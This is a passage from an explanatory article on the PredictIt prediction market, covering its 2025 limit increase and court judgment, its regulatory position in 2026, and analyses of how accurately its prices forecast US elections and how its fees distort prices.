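The investment limit now equals the most that federal law allows one person to give a candidate's campaign for one election, which was $3,500 in 2025. The Federal Election Commission adjusts that figure for inflation every two years, so PredictIt's limit will change with it without a new letter. Staff justified the increase from $850 partly by inflation since 2014, but inflation alone would have raised the limit only to about $1,150, so most of the increase was a decision to let people trade more.

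The second part was a final judgment from the Texas court on 22 July. PredictIt (2025) announced that the judgment declared the CFTC's earlier efforts and justifications for closing the market invalid, and barred the agency from trying again on the basis of PredictIt's "current structure and features". The CFTC very probably agreed to the judgment. PredictIt did not call it a consent judgment, but presented it as half of a resolution with the agency and thanked the acting chair, Caroline Pham, for her "constructive engagement".

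The judgment probably protects PredictIt more than the letter does. Staff left in place every term they had not amended, including their right to change or end the permission at their discretion. The judgment restricts how the CFTC can use that right. However, it may not protect PredictIt if the market adopts much higher limits or a different kind of contract, because those would not be part of its current structure.

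### PredictIt's position in December 2026

PredictIt still operates under the 2014 letter, as amended, and is not a registered exchange. Some reposted articles say otherwise, apparently because they confuse it with a separate Aristotle business. In September 2025 Aristotle received CFTC licences for an exchange and for a clearing house, which holds traders' collateral and settles their contracts. It sold both to Underdog, a fantasy-sports and betting company, in March 2026 but kept its role at PredictIt. Underdog would therefore own any market on AI benchmarks that the new exchange might list.

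The university has very probably handed control of PredictIt to the Consortium, since PredictIt now operates as the Consortium's project. But the amended letter only permitted the transfer, and its date does not seem to have been publicly announced.

The CFTC now actively supports prediction markets. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) describes a "sweeping campaign" by the agency to defend its authority over them through lawsuits and proposed rules, including one on event contracts in June. Proposed rules have no legal force until the CFTC adopts them, and even then, rules for registered exchanges would probably have little direct effect on PredictIt. A simpler form of registration for small markets could matter more and might eventually make the no-action letter unnecessary.

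State gambling law is a less predictable risk. On 7 July 2026 a federal court in New York refused to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi's sports contracts, and other courts have split on the same question. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*, the decision means that being a federally designated exchange does not by itself protect such contracts from state law. PredictIt has low limits and no sports markets, so states have less reason to pursue it. If one did, PredictIt would be in a weaker position than Kalshi, because it has no federal registration and the staff's letter has never protected it from state law.

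## How well PredictIt has forecast

PredictIt's prices have been reasonably accurate in the few elections where researchers have tested them. In the competitive states of 2020, they were about as accurate as a leading statistical model. In the 2024 presidential race, they were more accurate than three models but less accurate than prices on larger exchanges. Both results cover only a few contests, and PredictIt's fees and limits kept its prices from fully matching what its traders believed.

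### How to judge a forecast

Counting how often the favourite won is a poor test of PredictIt's accuracy, because most American races are safe. Someone who guessed in 2024 that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have been right in 44 of the 50.

Calibration, or how closely prices match the frequency of outcomes, is a better test. If PredictIt is well calibrated, about 70% of the events that trade at 70 cents will happen. Checking this takes many events, and even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. Someone who knew nothing about the candidates could achieve it by giving each party a 50% chance in every two-party race.

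The Brier score also reflects how much a forecaster knows. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, while a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Safe races make forecasters look better on this measure too. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf (2026) calculated that Kalshi's prices in the last month of the 2024 campaign scored 0.041 across all 56 state and district presidential contests, but 0.182 in the seven battleground states.

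### What the fees do to prices

Suppose a trader buys a Yes share at price p, in dollars. If the event happens, the share pays 0.9 + 0.1p after the 10% profit fee. The trader breaks even if the true probability, q, times that amount equals the price:

q = p / (0.9 + 0.1p)

Because of the profit fee, a trader who buys Yes at 60 cents breaks even only if the event has a 62.5% chance of happening. Traders who buy No pay the same fee. At 50 cents, each side needs a 52.6% chance of winning to break even, so the price can stay there when well-informed traders put the event's probability between 47.4% and 52.6%. The fee never distorts the price of a single contract by much more than 2.6 percentage points.

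The 5% withdrawal fee matters more for near-certainties. Someone who deposits money to buy a certain winner at 95 cents will lose money, because they will have 99.5 cents after the profit fee and about 94.5 cents after withdrawing it. New depositors therefore have no reason to pay more than 94 cents for a sure thing. This doesn't apply to traders who already have money on the site, because they will pay the withdrawal fee whatever they do, as Stershic and Gujral (2020) point out in *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets*. But they don't have much to gain. Under the old $850 limit, a trader could buy 894 shares at 95 cents and make about $40, with the money tied up until the result.

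Betting against a candidate priced at 5 cents means buying a No share for about 95 cents, to gain at most about 5 cents. Few people have a reason to make that bet, so long shots tend to stay overpriced. Stershic and Gujral cite a 2019 study by Restocchi and colleagues that found this bias in PredictIt's markets from 2014 to 2016, with less of it in markets that ran longer.

The profit fee distorts prices more in markets with several contracts. In April 2016, the three contracts in PredictIt's market on which party would win the presidency added up to $1.08. A trader could buy No on all three for $1.96 and be certain to collect $2.00, because only one of the three could lose. This kind of trade, called arbitrage, normally removes inconsistent prices because people keep making it until the profit is gone.

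Sethi (2016) explained why nobody did so here in *Fee-Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets*. PredictIt charges its fee on each winning contract without subtracting losses on the others. If neither major party had won, the trader would have gained 99 cents on two contracts, lost 95 cents on the third, and paid about 10 cents in fees, for a net loss of roughly 6 cents. On Intrade, an exchange that has since closed, the most active account of the 2012 election cycle made $62,000 with very little risk, typically by selling contracts on several candidates simultaneously.

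The distortion can be largest when one outcome is very unlikely. Sethi's example is a market with two contracts, at 99 cents and 10 cents. Buying No on both costs 91 cents and always pays $1, but if the long shot wins, the fee takes slightly more than the 9-cent profit, so those prices could last indefinitely. Sethi proposed charging the fee on a trader's net profit across the whole market, which would make the arbitrage worthwhile again.

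Stershic and Gujral measured how long such gaps lasted. They added up the daily closing prices in PredictIt's markets on the 2016 presidential election and the two parties' nominations, and did the same for the nomination markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, which charge no fee on profits. PredictIt's totals were well above $1 for nearly the whole period, while Iowa's differed from $1 for no more than several days at a time. PredictIt's totals fell sharply in late 2015, when the site introduced margin linking. After that, the fee cancelled out almost all the profit from arbitrage in the nomination markets, and the totals stayed above $1. By their formula, prices in a market that includes a 1-cent candidate can add up to about $1.11 before the simplest arbitrage trade makes money.

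Fees do not explain every gap. On 6 April 2016, the best bids for eight candidates in PredictIt's presidential market added up to $1.21. A trader who bet against all eight in the right proportions could have made 13 cents per set after the profit fee, with no risk, but the $850 limit would have capped the total profit at about $113. Iowa's limit is lower but restricts traders less, because they can hand back complete sets of contracts and start again, which PredictIt does not allow. Stershic and Gujral also suspected that the cap of 5,000 traders let inexperienced people take places from those who would have spotted the opportunity, though they did not test this.

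When a market's prices add up to more than a dollar, researchers usually divide each price by the total. This can understate a favourite's chances. For example, if the prices are 99 and 10 cents, the favourite is given a 91% chance, even though traders were willing to pay 99 cents.

### The elections of 2016, 2020 and 2022

On the day before the 2016 election, Trump's contract stood at 22 cents, according to Crane and Strumpf. He won, which gives that price a Brier score of 0.61. That is a poor score, but events with a 22% chance happen more than one time in five, so a single election is not enough to show that the price was wrong.

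The evidence for 2020 is much better. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (Sethi, Seager and colleagues, 2021) compared PredictIt with The Economist's statistical model, which combined polls with factors such as economic conditions and presidential approval. The study used daily forecasts for 13 competitive states from 1 April to 2 November, the day before the election. It left out safe states partly because PredictIt's incentives distort prices near the extremes.

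PredictIt and the model were almost tied over the whole period, with average Brier scores of 0.1539 and 0.1523. PredictIt's prices were more accurate in the spring, especially in April, and the model was somewhat more accurate from September on.

The model and PredictIt made different mistakes. On the eve of the election, the model gave Biden a 78% chance in Florida and 67% in North Carolina, and he lost both. PredictIt's prices were too cautious about Minnesota and New Hampshire, which he won easily. PredictIt's prices were useful even to someone who already had the model, because a simple average of the two forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1228 that day, compared with 0.1339 for the model and 0.1414 for PredictIt (lower is better). An average can never beat both forecasts in any one state, but this one avoided the biggest errors, which raise the Brier score most.

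In Wisconsin, Biden's contract closed at 70 cents on the eve of the election and Trump's at 33, which implies a 68% chance for Biden. The model gave him 97%. Biden won the state by about 0.6 percentage points, so the model scores better, but 68% seems at least as sensible a forecast for such a close result. The comparison also covers only thirteen states, which tend to move together, so it tests few independent events no matter how many days of forecasts each state has.

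Sethi and colleagues then simulated a trader who believed the model and had $1,000 to invest on PredictIt in each state. The trader made a profit of $2,045, or 16%, before PredictIt's fees, which would have taken roughly half of it. If Trump had won both Arizona and Wisconsin, which Biden carried by a combined 31,141 votes, the trader would have lost money even without fees.

In an earlier study, which Crane and Strumpf summarise, Harry Crane and Darrion Vinson ran a similar test with forecasts from the polling site FiveThirtyEight. A trader who followed those forecasts in 2020 would have profited only on near-certain contracts, whose prices were held below $1 by PredictIt's fees and limits. In the contests that were in doubt, PredictIt's prices were more accurate than FiveThirtyEight's forecasts.

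PredictIt's prices looked least accurate after voting in the 2020 presidential election had ended. News organisations called the election for Biden on 7 November. The next day, traders exchanged more than 2.7 million contracts on six contested states that Biden had won. Sethi and colleagues calculate that the prices still implied a 14% chance for Trump in Arizona and 7% in Nevada.

Fees can explain Nevada, more or less. Someone who deposited money to buy Biden at 93 cents would have had about 94.3 cents after both fees, which is hardly worth the effort. They explain less of the gap in Arizona, where a buyer at 86 cents would have made about 9%. (The actual price was probably a few cents higher, because 86% is the figure after dividing by the total.)

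*Evidence of Prediction Market Inefficiency From PredictIt’s 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Markets* attributes the prices to traders who had seen misinformation and believed that Trump had won. Sethi and colleagues likewise suspect that a group of traders convinced of a Trump victory had been moving prices before election day. This explanation is more likely than the theory that traders thought Trump's lawsuits had a real chance of succeeding. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* rejects that theory because people in PredictIt's market on the Electoral College margin were betting on Trump to win by 280 votes or more. Even if he had overturned the result in all six contested states, he would have won by only 84.

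In the 2022 midterms, FiveThirtyEight's forecasts scored better than the prices on PredictIt and other prediction markets, according to Asterisk. Three months earlier, the CFTC had told PredictIt to close, which may have discouraged some traders, but that would not explain why the other markets also trailed.

### The 2024 election

Two studies of 2024 rank PredictIt very differently. Crane and Strumpf compared eight forecasts of the presidential race from 7 October to 5 November, using data that Kalshi, PredictIt and others supplied:

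| Forecaster | Type | Average chance of a Trump win | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Exchange | 59.5% | 0.166 |
| Betfair | Betting exchange | About 58% | 0.176 |
| UK bookmakers | Betting odds | About 58% | 0.179 |
| Kalshi | Exchange | About 57% | 0.185 |
| PredictIt | Exchange with an $850 limit | 53% | 0.219 |
| Silver Bulletin | Poll-based model | 50–51% | 0.241 |
| FiveThirtyEight | Poll-based model | 50–51% | 0.252 |
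| The Economist | Poll-based model | 50–51% | 0.252 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks because it covers only one race. Each score depends almost entirely on how high the forecast probability of a Trump win was. If Harris had won, the ranking would have roughly reversed, with the models at the top and Polymarket at the bottom.

PredictIt's scores were much closer to Kalshi's in the other contests that Crane and Strumpf could compare. In the presidential races in Georgia and Wisconsin, PredictIt's prices scored 0.193 and Kalshi's scored 0.182. In the Arizona and Ohio Senate races, PredictIt's scored 0.119 and Kalshi's scored 0.117.

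In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 markets on PredictIt, Kalshi, Polymarket and the Iowa Electronic Markets in the last five weeks of the campaign, and ranked PredictIt first for accuracy. They found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. According to a revised abstract, PredictIt's figure is for the eve of the election and the averages cover all active political markets.

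But the exchanges covered different questions. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed many niche markets, such as on a candidate's exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. These were the least accurate, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). Once Clinton and Huang adjusted for question type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

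That is a point in PredictIt's favour, but questions of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. The winner of Wyoming, for example, is much easier to predict than the winner of Wisconsin. The 93% figure also has the same weakness as counting winners, since it gives a price of 51 cents on the correct outcome as much credit as a price of 99 cents.

Kalshi spokesman Jack Such told DL News, in *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets", that calibration is the right measure, and that Kalshi is almost perfectly calibrated. His objection to the percentages is fair, because a well-calibrated exchange with many toss-up questions will get a lot of them "wrong". But it does not settle which exchange's prices are more informative.

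Clinton replied that the paper was not mainly about accuracy. Its main finding was that prices for the same presidential contract differed between exchanges, and that their daily changes were largely unrelated. Clinton took this to mean that traders were often reacting to each other rather than to political news. The prices for Harris and Trump also did not add up to $1 on 62 of the 65 days before the election. On PredictIt, at least, a total slightly above $1 is expected because of the profit fee, so that result alone does not show that anyone missed a profit.

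### Did the small stakes help?

According to Crane and Strumpf, *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2026), by the economist Eric Zitzewitz, studies how the $850 limit affected PredictIt's prices.

Crane and Strumpf think PredictIt's limit made its forecasts less accurate. On a large exchange, people who trade for profit can outweigh those who back the candidate they like. Kalshi's traders in 2024 were mostly young men and lived disproportionately in Democratic areas. But those with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and when traders were weighted by money, the politics of their home areas had no detectable connection with the side they bet on. PredictIt's limit prevents a small group of active traders from dominating.

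To see whether politics mattered more on PredictIt than on Kalshi, Crane and Strumpf looked at 962 people who bought shares in PredictIt's 2016 market on Trump against Clinton. Registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats 36%, a much wider gap than on Kalshi. However, only 239 of these traders were registered with a major party, and the Kalshi figures are based on how traders' neighbours voted, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. People who had donated to Clinton's campaign were more likely to bet on Trump, perhaps as a hedge against his winning.

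The main argument for a low limit is that it stops one rich trader from moving the price. Sethi and colleagues note that this happened on Intrade in 2012. In 2024 a single trader reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump through several Polymarket accounts, and Polymarket's Trump price averaged 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of that difference the trader caused. But the trader was right, and Polymarket had the best score.

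It is unclear whether markets with more money in them generally forecast better. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House districts attracted only $236,000 in total and scored 0.241, much worse than FiveThirtyEight's 0.192. This fits Crane and Strumpf's argument, but the contracts had been open for only six days. Clinton and Huang found that heavily traded markets were no more accurate than others after accounting for the type of question.

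On balance, the limits probably hurt PredictIt's forecasts. The clearest case is November 2020, when thousands of people were buying contracts on an outcome that was already almost impossible. Anyone who recognized this could bet only $850 against them in each contract, and the trader cap could keep newcomers out.

The looser limits of July 2025 should make such mistakes easier to correct, although the fees will still leave some long shots overpriced. The 2026 midterms were the first national elections under the new terms. Crane and Strumpf's comparison and Clinton and Huang's both end in 2024. Results from Kalshi or Polymarket are no substitute for PredictIt's, because those exchanges have different fees, limits and traders.
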